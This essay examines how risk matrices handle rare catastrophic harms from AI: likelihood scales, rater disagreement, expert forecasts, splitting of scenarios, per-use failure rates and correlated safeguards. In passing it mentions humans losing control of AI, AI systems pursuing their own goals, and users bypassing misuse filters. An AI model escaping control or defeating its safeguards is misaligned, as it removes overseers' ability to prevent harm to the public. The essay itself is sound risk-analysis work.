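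For the risks that do qualify, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely ones. They therefore exclude the most extreme outcomes before plotting the risk. This suits a document used to plan stockpiles and emergency responses, since planners can do little about a disaster that leaves nobody to respond. But the register is a poor model for an AI company deciding whether to release a product that might cause such a disaster.

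The government assesses AI itself by a separate method. Its 2026 guide classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, including the effects of AI's use and capabilities. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister replied that the government keeps all the risks under review and pointed out that AI is among the chronic ones (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

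Officials must also show how chronic risks interact with emergencies and make them worse, so AI can still affect the rating of a cyberattack or a pandemic. A gradual loss of control fits the chronic category well, but both assessments could easily omit a sudden one, because it doesn't fit that category and isn't simply a worse version of a cyberattack or a power cut.

### Telling one in a million from one in ten million

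An obvious objection to scales this long is that nobody can tell whether an AI harm has a likelihood of 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The objection is right about estimates, since even 100,000 years without the disaster would do little to show which figure is correct.

People even make mistakes with small probabilities that they could look up or calculate. The UK method paper converts 1 in 100,000 into 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate their likelihood levels with poker hands and put a straight flush in a more likely level than four of a kind, although four of a kind is about 17 times as likely (roughly 1 in 4,200 versus 1 in 72,000).

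Very small probabilities can be useful, as in aviation, where Wisakanto and colleagues note that some safety requirements require the probability of catastrophic failure to be below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft designers, like nuclear engineers, can estimate such probabilities from the failure rates of parts, but a neural network can't be broken down into parts in this way.

But removing the lowest rows doesn't solve the problem. If a matrix stops at 1 in 1,000, everything rarer goes in the bottom row, and the company has to accept or reject all of it together. Longer scales at least make clear what the company would need to show before calling a risk tolerable. They work best with a rule that assessors must use the highest likelihood level that the evidence can't exclude.

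Suppose the company's assessors can show only that a disaster that would kill 10 million people has a probability below 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected loss could then be almost 10,000 deaths a year, compared with a limit of one. The actual risk may be smaller, but the company hasn't shown that it is tolerable.

To justify a lower level, Wisakanto and colleagues allow "arguments from inability", in which evidence shows that a model lacks an ability the disaster would require. This is the most promising route, but it depends on how reliable the tests are. Suppose the testers had a 1 in 100 chance of missing the ability, and a model with that ability would cause the disaster with a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 a year. The overall likelihood is then 1 in 100,000 a year. To reach 1 in 10 million a year, the company would need tests with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the ability, and it would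 be hard to show that any current test is that reliable.

The rule could stop the release of almost any highly capable model if applied strictly. The directors could respond by restricting the model, improving the evidence or openly raising their limit. All of these seem better than letting an assessor write "1 in 10 million" to get the model released.

### Whether irreversible harm deserves extra weight

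Two risks can have the same expected loss even though people could recover from only one of them. A 1 in 5 million chance of a billion deaths and a 1 in 500 chance of 100,000 deaths both have an expected loss of 200 deaths, and both score 6 in Wisakanto and colleagues' table. The ratings follow expected deaths only roughly, and they don't consistently add weight for permanence. The top severity level includes both 500 million deaths, after which humanity could rebuild, and a permanent loss of human control.

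One argument for treating such risks differently is that people learn from disasters they survive. Compare a 1 in 10 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million. Each has an expected loss of 100 deaths a year, or about 5,000 over 50 years if nothing changes. But suppose the first accident leads to a complete fix. The expected toll from accidents over the 50 years is then only about 995 deaths:

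(1 − 0.9⁵⁰) × 1,000 ≈ 995

The catastrophe's expected toll stays at about 5,000, because a fix that arrives after 10 million deaths is too late to reduce it much. The yearly figures were equal only because they left out learning. This is a reason to calculate expected loss over a longer period, and it holds even if a death in a catastrophe counts the same as a death in an accident.

A death count for extinction would include about eight billion people but omit the later generations that would never exist. People disagree about how much their absence matters morally. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal should count it as part of the consequence, perhaps with its own severity level. Also adding a general weight for large disasters would risk counting the same loss twice.

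A company might still want a weight because it is more averse to large disasters than expected loss implies. On tenfold scales, it can replace the simple sum with:

priority = likelihood score + w × consequence score

If w is 1, equal expected losses get equal priority. If the company sets w at 2, a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths scores 1 + (2 × 5) = 11. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths also scores 3 + (2 × 4) = 11, although its expected loss is ten times as large (1,000 deaths a year compared with 100). The people who would die in the more likely disaster could reasonably object that their deaths count for less. A high weight also gives the most influence to the top of the severity scale, where the estimates are often the most speculative.

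Weighting harms by size is also a crude way to allow for irreversibility, because small events can be irreversible too. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a developer can no longer withdraw a model once its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) have leaked or been published. A severity scale based on deaths would put a leak that injures nobody at the bottom, even though the leak permanently removes one way of stopping later harm.

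It would therefore be better to record irreversibility separately from severity. When two risks have similar expected losses, the company should deal with the irreversible one first, because it could not correct a mistake there later. If the directors want irreversible risks to outrank much larger reversible ones, they should state how many additional expected deaths they are willing to accept.

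## How people choose and read the categories

Two people rating the same risk often choose different rows or columns, even on a well-designed matrix. Directors who later read the rating may take it to mean something its author didn't intend. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with familiar hazards such as floods, accidents and computer security threats.

### How far raters disagree

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, examined hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings stayed widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the differences to worldviews, beliefs and psychological factors that assessors seldom acknowledge. For example, someone who values adventure could rate a climbing frame differently from someone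 who thinks a council should prevent every injury, and better data on falls might not resolve the disagreement.

Professionals also disagree about events in their own field. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a study at a large European airline, 10 accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level for 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate. People at an AI company would probably agree even less about a disaster nobody has seen.

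*A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* cites earlier work in which some raters differed by several orders of magnitude. On a scale where each row is ten times the one below, a difference of three orders of magnitude is three rows. In the paper's own study, raters tended to give lower severity ratings when they were less certain. If people assessing AI risks do the same, they will underrate catastrophes, because almost any honest assessor is uncertain about them.

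### Drifting towards the middle

Raters also seem to avoid the ends of a scale. Siefert and Smith (2010), in *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, counted where 1,412 entries fell on industrial five-by-five matrices:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58 | 272 | 754 | 288 | 40 |
| Consequence | 20 | 145 | 538 | 599 | 110 |

More than half the entries have the middle likelihood, and only 7% have the lowest or highest. Consequence ratings lean towards severe, but assessors used the top level for only 8% of entries. Siefert and Smith attribute this pattern to bias. But nobody knows the true values, and real risks might cluster in the middle. Engineers have little reason to record a trivial risk, and they may already have fixed anything both likely and disastrous. The counts alone are weak evidence of bias, but *Risk Matrices* (Pickering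 and Cowley, 2010) describes the same habit of avoiding the lowest and highest likelihoods, citing work that goes back to 1951. Pickering and Cowley also warn that some assessors adjust the likelihood or consequence until the matrix gives the score they want.

Siefert and Smith illustrate one possible cause with a question about how many hours of television people watch each week. One version offers answers from "1–4" to more than 20 hours, and another from "1–2" to more than 10. In their illustration, people tick the third option in both versions, which means 9 to 12 hours in the first and 5 or 6 in the second.

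Adding rows to a likelihood scale can shift people's estimates by changing which value sits in the middle. The AI company's five rows run from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000 a year, with 1 in 1,000 in the middle. If the company adds two rows to reach 1 in 10 million, the middle becomes 1 in 10,000. An assessor with no firm view who picks the middle row could then give an estimate ten times lower. The extra rows are still worth having, but assessors should write down a probability before they see the grid.

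A rare catastrophe belongs in the lowest likelihood row and the highest consequence column, so this habit of avoiding the end categories would move it up a row and back a column. On the company's matrix, its rating would stay the same, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million are both medium risks. But the board would see a likelihood that is too high and a death toll that is too low.

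Siefert and Smith also draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In that theory people give a probability p the weight

π(p) = p^δ ÷ [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

where δ is about 0.69 for losses. A 90% chance gets a weight of about 78%, and a 1 in 100,000 chance gets a weight of about 1 in 2,800, which is two rows higher on the company's matrix. That second figure is speculative. The formula describes how people react to chances they already know, and Kahneman and Tversky fitted it to gambles with chances of 1% or more. It doesn't establish that experts overestimate very small probabilities they have to work out for themselves.

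### How readers interpret "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses seven phrases for probability and defines each one with numbers. "Unlikely" means below 33%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Psychologists tested sentences from its reports on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so "very unlikely" events sounded more likely than the panel meant. In an American study, interpretations also varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change. Two directors who disagree about AI might likewise read the same "unlikely" differently.

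A key helps readers less than numbers placed in the text. In one experiment, participants who saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]", came closer to the official meanings than those who could consult the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked or those who had no guidance.

Budescu (2016), one of the psychologists behind this research, recommended that the IPCC keep its seven phrases but always print a numerical range beside each one. He also wanted the ranges redrawn so that they match how the public naturally reads the words and don't overlap. At present "likely" officially covers 66% to 100%, so it includes "very likely", although a reader could easily assume it stops at 90%.

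Even if readers understood them perfectly, these phrases would be of little use for rare catastrophes. The lowest one, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster and a 1 in 10 million chance get the same description. An AI company could follow Budescu's advice by printing "up to 1 in 100,000 a year" next to the verbal label in the matrix row.

### How readers compare cells

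*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments. In the first, 1,426 UK adults saw hypothetical flood risks in a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a grid whose cells grew with the risk, or a short paragraph of text. Most could read a grid, with average scores of about 6.8 out of 8 on basic questions such as which of two risks was more likely. They did much worse on 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a likelihood more. The grid with growing cells had the highest average on these questions, 7.75, only slightly above the 7.21 for text.

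The second experiment had 1,273 new participants. The instructions explained that each level was five times the one before. Some participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also varied whether each level's explanation appeared in a separate key or beside the level. The table gives average scores out of 18 on the comparison questions.

| Labels and explanation | Standard grid | Growing cells | Text |
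|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the overall average from 7.61 to 10.39. The average still improved when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading a number off the axis.

In their leaflet about the research, Sutherland and Protopopescu credit their redesigned matrix with raising scores from 7 to 11 out of 18. That matrix combines growing cells with new labels, and the labels seem to account for nearly all of the improvement. Scores were 10.86 with a standard grid that used the same labels, and 10.91 with one version of the text. A designer who copied only the growing cells would probably get little of the benefit.

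The participants were members of the public, few of whom had used a matrix before, so experienced directors might do better. The test also gave text an advantage because it involved only one or two risks at a time, and a page of prose about forty risks would be much harder to follow than a grid.

For the AI company's tenfold scales, the equivalent labels are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. People can also safely multiply these labels, because the products are proportional to the expected losses. The rare catastrophe that scored 1 × 5 in the earlier comparison would score 1 × 10,000, the middling risk with the same expected loss would score 100 × 100, and the smaller risk would score 10 × 100.

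Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred reductions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. Suppose the company can afford one of two safeguards, each for a different disaster that would kill 10 million people. The first cuts the likelihood from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, preventing 9,000 expected deaths a year. The second cuts it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, preventing 900. Only the second changes the rating, from high to medium, so the bias favours it even though it prevents far fewer expected deaths.

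Sutherland and Protopopescu advise against colour when the aim is to inform people. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post about the same effect, adds that colour could help persuade people to act, for instance where a boundary marks the level at which an organisation requires mitigation. Using colour this way seems sensible if the boundary reflects a real decision rule, but many boundaries don't.

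### What AI experts expect

AI experts face a harder task than the people in these studies because they have no record of past catastrophes to learn from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

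The survey covered 24 risks. For each one, experts spread 100 points over five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this for both a "business as usual" future and a future with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. They rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Experts also said which groups and industries were most vulnerable, who was responsible for acting, and which three risks worried them most.

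These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
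| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent, with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because the study didn't ask about the joint probability and the risks probably overlap.

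"Catastrophic" is also broader here than it sounds. It includes more than a million deaths and threats to humanity's existence, but also financial losses of $100 billion or more and power failures across several countries. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal arguably qualifies. The 21.5% therefore covers all of these outcomes, not just a million deaths. The average severity scores are even less informative, because averaging assumes equal steps between levels. False information scores only 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities, although its chance of catastrophe is little more than half as large.

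The confidence intervals describe how precisely the study measured the average, and individual opinions varied much more. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities rated that risk, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly

(26.4 − 16.9) ÷ (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

That is a very wide spread around an average of 21.5%. If three-quarters of a panel said 5% and a quarter said 71%, the average would be the same and the spread similar, but no expert's estimate would be close to the average. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed about severity most in the tails, and that they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical rates.

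The sample may over-represent worried experts, because some nominated themselves and all of them rated risks in areas they had chosen to work on. Their lists of top concerns also varied widely. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

### Specialists, forecasters and the pace of AI

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes an earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. From June to October 2022, the 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the specialists' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and debate barely narrowed the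 gap.

Spread evenly over 78 years, those figures are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,500 a year, which puts them one row apart on a scale with tenfold steps. With eight billion people at risk, the expected losses are about 3 million and 390,000 deaths a year. Directors who accept at most one expected death a year would reject both. These estimates cover all AI worldwide, so a single company could argue that it contributes only a share of the risk. To meet the directors' limit, it would have to show that its share was below about 1 in 390,000, even on the superforecasters' figure. The disagreement between the two estimates therefore matters less to the decision than it first appears to.

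When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, specialists had given a 24.6% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and superforecasters had given it 9.7%. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

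The resolved questions give little reason to think the specialists are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all of those questions, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

People have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest below the actual pace, AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, including the figures he published in March 2025 for AI's abilities at the end of 2026. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and almost exactly right on the mathematics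 benchmark FrontierMath. The main exception was a benchmark for cybersecurity, an area where a surprise could be dangerous. The median forecast for that benchmark was 20 percentage points too low.

Faster progress undermines any low rating that assumes AI models will lack some ability for years. A company that relies on such an assumption should write it next to the rating and check it with every new model. Faster progress doesn't by itself prove that estimates of harm are too low, because better AI can also help defenders.

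### Turning many opinions into one cell

Suppose five of the AI company's assessors separately estimate the yearly chance that its model causes a disaster with 10 million deaths. Their answers are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, and twice 1 in 100,000. The rating depends on how the company combines them:

| Method | Yearly likelihood | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1 in 100,000 | Medium | A department head can approve it |
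| Median | 1 in 10,000 | High | The board decides |
| Mean | About 1 in 450 | Very high | The release stops |

If the directors care about expected loss and have no reason to trust one assessor more than another, they should use the mean. A one-in-five chance that the most worried assessor is right alone contributes 20,000 expected deaths a year. But using the mean allows one careless answer to stop a release. The median protects against that, but it could also lead the directors to overlook the only assessor who has noticed a real problem.

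Median forecasts in the tournament were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, which seems to support using the median. However, many of the resolved questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. Ignoring a worried minority will look wise on such questions, except in the rare cases where the minority is correct.

On average, the Delphi experts gave each of the 24 risks between a 5% and a 12% chance of catastrophe with safeguards. The UK's National Risk Register has a single likelihood level for everything from 5% to 25%, so a matrix using that scale would put all 24 risks in the same cell and could not rank them.

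### Whether training and structure help

A company can define every level with numbers, train its assessors and use a structured process to collect their opinions. Numbers help readers, and both the climate research and the Winton Centre experiments support printing them where people will see them, although even the best group in the Winton Centre experiments got only about 61% of comparisons right. Numbers don't help much with the estimate itself, because two assessors can agree on what 1 in 100,000 means and still disagree about whether a harm is that likely.

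The evidence for training is less encouraging. Ball and Watt's assessors had plenty of time to learn and reflect, but their ratings of leisure hazards remained scattered. Rating these hazards involves values as well as facts, so training might work better on a purely technical question, but estimating the risk of AI catastrophe also involves both.

A company could instead select its assessors by testing them. The airline study also used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and found only four reliable enough to use as experts. Testing is a good idea where suitable questions exist, but there are none for AI catastrophes, and the tournament results suggest that accuracy on short-term questions is a poor substitute.

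Structured discussion did not produce agreement about catastrophe in either the tournament or the Delphi study, but it can reveal the reasons behind people's estimates. In the Delphi comments on AI systems pursuing their own goals, some experts doubted the risk because they think AI has no real goals. Another expert expected models to complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own by 2030, which would make sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure possible. The company can test how long a task its model can finish, even though it can't check these experts' probabilities of catastrophe.

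## How splitting or grouping scenarios changes a rating

Assessors who agree on every probability can still rate the same harm differently if they disagree about what counts as one risk. Suppose the AI company labels two rows of its tenfold matrix "unlikely", for a 1% to 10% chance a year, and "rare", for 0.1% to 1%. Its assessors think there is a 2% chance each year that the company's model contributes to a disaster that kills a million people. That chance falls in the "unlikely" row, where a disaster of this size gets a very high rating, which stops the release.

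A colleague then lists four ways the disaster could happen and divides the 2% equally among them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that at most one can happen in any year.

| Entry in the risk register | Chance a year | Label | Rating | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster from any cause | 2% | Unlikely | Very high | 20,000 |
| Attack by a terrorist group | 0.5% | Rare | High | 5,000 |
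| Attack by a lone individual | 0.5% | Rare | High | 5,000 |
| Attack by a state | 0.5% | Rare | High | 5,000 |
| Laboratory accident | 0.5% | Rare | High | 5,000 |

The board can approve a high risk, so the release could now go ahead after four approvals. The total chance is still 2% and the expected loss is still 20,000 deaths a year. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting".

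Four pathways were enough here because 2% is near the bottom of its band. An 8% risk split four ways would give four 2% risks, all still "unlikely". On a tenfold scale, it takes ten equal parts to guarantee a drop of one row and 100 to guarantee a drop of two. To get the disaster down to medium, which a department head can approve, the company would need more than 200 pathways. Five kinds of attacker, five ways around the safeguards and ten pathogens would make 250 combinations, with an average chance of 1 in 12,500 each, and the board might never see any of them.

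This can happen without any dishonesty. Engineers need detailed scenarios to work out which safeguards would help, so the best-studied danger may well end up with the most entries and the lowest ratings, and may rank below a danger that the company has hardly examined and left as a single entry.

Published lists of AI risks have no standard level of detail. In Chin's survey, one work divides existential risk from AI into two pathways, another divides catastrophic risk into four categories, and a third has six types based on who is accountable. Chin finds the categories fairly subjective.

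### Why ratings can't be added up

IEC 31010 warns that users can't add ratings together. In the company's matrix, for example, a low rating can mean anything from 0.0001 to 1 expected death a year, so a register of 300 low risks could total anywhere from 0.03 to 300. If the directors' limit of one expected death a year applies to the whole company, the register would look the same whether the total was well within that limit or 300 times the limit.

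Adding the scores doesn't give the combined risk, because the scores are logarithms. Two risks that each score 4 have a combined score of about 4.3. Adding their scores would give 8, which means an expected loss 10,000 times that of either one.

The company can add expected deaths, even if the risks are related, as long as it doesn't count any death twice. It can add probabilities only if no two of the events can happen together; otherwise the sum overstates the chance that at least one will happen. Both calculations require the original estimates, but many registers keep only the rating. The UK Ministry of Defence considers matrices good for comparing risks within one system, but not for understanding the absolute size of the risk.

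### Likelihood per use and likelihood per year

Stating a likelihood per use splits a risk even more finely. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of a particular failure in each interaction, and people have a billion interactions with it each day. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one failure that day is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%

If an AI system handles a billion interactions a day and each has a 1 in a billion chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a week is 99.9%. An assessor who rated the failure per interaction would put it far below the lowest row of the matrix, although it would happen about 365 times a year. To reduce the chance of even one failure a year to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 36 million billion interactions.

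Most failures kill nobody, so a catastrophe is much less likely than a failure. If one failure in 10 million led to a disaster, 365 failures a year would mean a yearly chance of about 1 in 27,000. If the number of interactions rose tenfold, the disaster's likelihood rating would move up a row even though the model hadn't changed. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that ratings for different systems may not be comparable even on a common matrix, because the number of people exposed and the rate of use can differ.

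Testing can't easily settle such small failure rates. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the result rules out (with 95% confidence) only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. At a billion interactions a day, that still allows 3 million daily failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more out of each test. Instead of recording only whether a model gave a harmful answer, they estimated the probability that each query would produce one. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

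chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The riskiest queries contribute much of this total, and a large deployment will include riskier queries than a small test. Jones and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it to predict how risky the riskiest query in a larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

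That is accurate enough to choose a row, give or take one, on a matrix whose rows each span a factor of ten. But the forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in queries, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion interactions is a millionfold increase. They also depend on test queries and real ones coming from the same distribution, and a determined attacker has every reason to send queries unlike those in the tests.

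*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied a similar forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on common inputs can work. The paper proposes training models so that their rare failures are easier to forecast.

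### When several pathways share a cause

The 63% figure also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when every user is talking to a copy of the same model. Suppose failures come in batches of 1,000 because others copy anyone who finds a way around the safeguards. If the average is still one failure a day, the chance of any failure on a given day drops from 63% to about 0.1%, but a day with any failures has at least 1,000.

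Scenarios can have the same individual entries in a risk register whether or not they share a cause. Suppose four pathways could each lead to a disaster that kills a million people, and more than one such disaster could happen in the same year. Each pathway requires a misuse filter to fail, which has a 1% chance, and then has a 50% chance of leading to disaster. Every entry therefore shows 0.5%, whether the company has four independent filters or one filter that guards all four pathways.

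| | Four independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one disaster in a year | 1.99% | 0.94% |
| Two or more disasters in a year | 0.015% | 0.69% |
| Expected deaths a year | 20,000 | 20,000 |

With the shared filter, two or more disasters in one year are about 46 times as likely. The chance of at least one disaster is lower, so a company that looked only at that figure would move the risk from "unlikely" to "rare". It would also need to rate the risk of at least 2 million deaths, which is rated very high on its matrix.

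Safeguards can share causes of failure too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

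The real figure will be somewhere between these two, but even a small correlation can make the first calculation far too low. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, the overall risk is at least 10 million times the figure that assumes independence. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might be such a condition. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended, against seven ways they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure the correlations, so it can't provide a number for a risk register. It is still a reason to expect a company that multiplies its safeguards' failure rates together to show that the failures are independent.

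### Ranking risks and dividing a budget

Using a ranked list of risks to decide which safeguards to fund is also a problem when one safeguard protects against several pathways. The ranking depends on the size of each risk, but a safeguard's value depends on its cost and on how much it reduces all the risks it affects.

Suppose the AI company has $10 million to spend. Its largest risk is that someone steals the model, with an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. Three kinds of misuse come next, with expected losses of 60, 50 and 40 deaths a year.

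| Measure | Cost | Effect | Expected deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data centre | $10 million | Cuts theft from 100 to 20 | 80 |
| Better misuse filter | $6 million | Halves all three misuse risks | 75 |
| Staff vetting | $4 million | Cuts theft from 100 to 70 | 30 |

A manager who starts at the top of the list of risks and buys the strongest protection against theft will spend the whole budget on the data centre and prevent 80 expected deaths a year. The filter and the vetting together cost the same and would prevent 105 expected deaths a year. The filter is easy to overlook because none of the risks it reduces is at the top of the list.

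Ranking the measures instead, by expected deaths prevented per dollar, gives the right answer here. But *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list can still fail when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice.

Suppose a company can afford two of three equally expensive safeguards against the same disaster. Two are filters, each with a 60% chance of stopping it, but they use the same detection software, so either both work or neither does. The third is an identity check on users, which has an independent 50% chance of stopping it. A priority list puts the two filters first, but together they still have only a 60% chance of stopping the disaster. One filter and the identity check together have an 80% chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.5).

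Cox therefore recommends choosing the best combination of measures, much as an investor chooses a portfolio, instead of scoring each one separately. A full optimisation needs estimates of how well each safeguard works and how their failures are related, and for catastrophic AI harms those may be little better than guesses. Even without precise figures, the company can avoid buying two filters with the same weakness if its engineers know that both use the same software. A ranked list is a reasonable shortcut when the measures cost about the same, work about equally well and each affect a different risk.

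### Fixing the level of description in advance

The standard response to accident splitting is to decide how to group scenarios before rating them, as IEC 31010 advises, and then to rate the total chance of each severe outcome across all pathways. If the company's register has one entry for "a million deaths from any use of our models", dividing the causes more finely won't change that entry's rating.

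Aviation limits the chance of each catastrophic failure condition to 1 in a billion per flight hour, a figure that depends on how many such conditions are assumed. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the method to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators wanted the chance of a severe accident caused by the aircraft's systems to be below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Checking the combined total for every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that chance. If an aircraft had 300 conditions, all exactly at the limit, the total would be three times the target.

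Manufacturers have to add up the chances of every combination of faults that leads to a failure condition, so they can't meet the limit by splitting the condition into smaller ones. One of the FAA's worked examples has seven combinations. The most likely has a chance of 0.4 in a billion per flight hour, and together they come to about 0.9 in a billion, just within the limit.

The same design fails a separate check for hidden faults. Engineers assume that one such fault has already occurred, then add up the chances of each single further failure that would then cause a catastrophe. The sum should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, but for one fault in the example it is 3 in 100,000. An AI company could use the same check by assuming that someone has already defeated its misuse filter without anyone noticing. With the shared filter described above, the chance of at least one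 disaster that year would then be 94%.

For an AI developer, the reply demands a good deal of work. The developer has to choose a list of severe outcomes and keep it the same from one model to the next, since the published taxonomies won't settle the matter. It then needs a limit for the total risk, which it can divide among the outcomes. If the directors accept one expected death a year and divide it equally among ten outcomes, an outcome with 10 million deaths has to stay below 1 in 100 million a year. The developer also has to forecast how much people will use its models across all its products, and check which pathways depend on the same safeguard. (Causal models can help to combine pathways that interact.)

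The hardest part is including pathways that nobody has listed. Aircraft engineers have a defined set of systems to work through, yet the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose AI model, so a total that covers only the known pathways is too low. The developer should add an explicit allowance for the rest. If the four pathways in the first example add up to 2%, but the assessors think those pathways account for only about half of the risk, the register should show 4%.

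## What one rating leaves out when probabilities are poorly known

Even if a register covers every pathway, the company still has to put each disaster in one cell. Consider the AI company's earlier estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that, in the coming year, someone releases a pathogen made with the model's help. Assume that any release kills at least 1,000 people and could kill far more. The assessors have to enter a single death toll and a single likelihood, and the finished cell won't show how they arrived at either.

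### One death toll for a whole range of outcomes

Some harms have no typical size. Statisticians often describe them with a Pareto distribution, in which most events are small but enormous ones are not rare enough to ignore. If m is the smallest possible harm and α is an exponent,

chance that a harm is at least x = (m ÷ x)^α

With an exponent α of 1.1, a disaster ten times as large is only about 12.6 (10^1.1) times less likely. If the smallest harm is 1, the median is 2^(1/α), or about 1.9, and the mean is α ÷ (α − 1), or 11. For the pathogen, the median release kills about 1,900 people and the mean death toll is 11,000.

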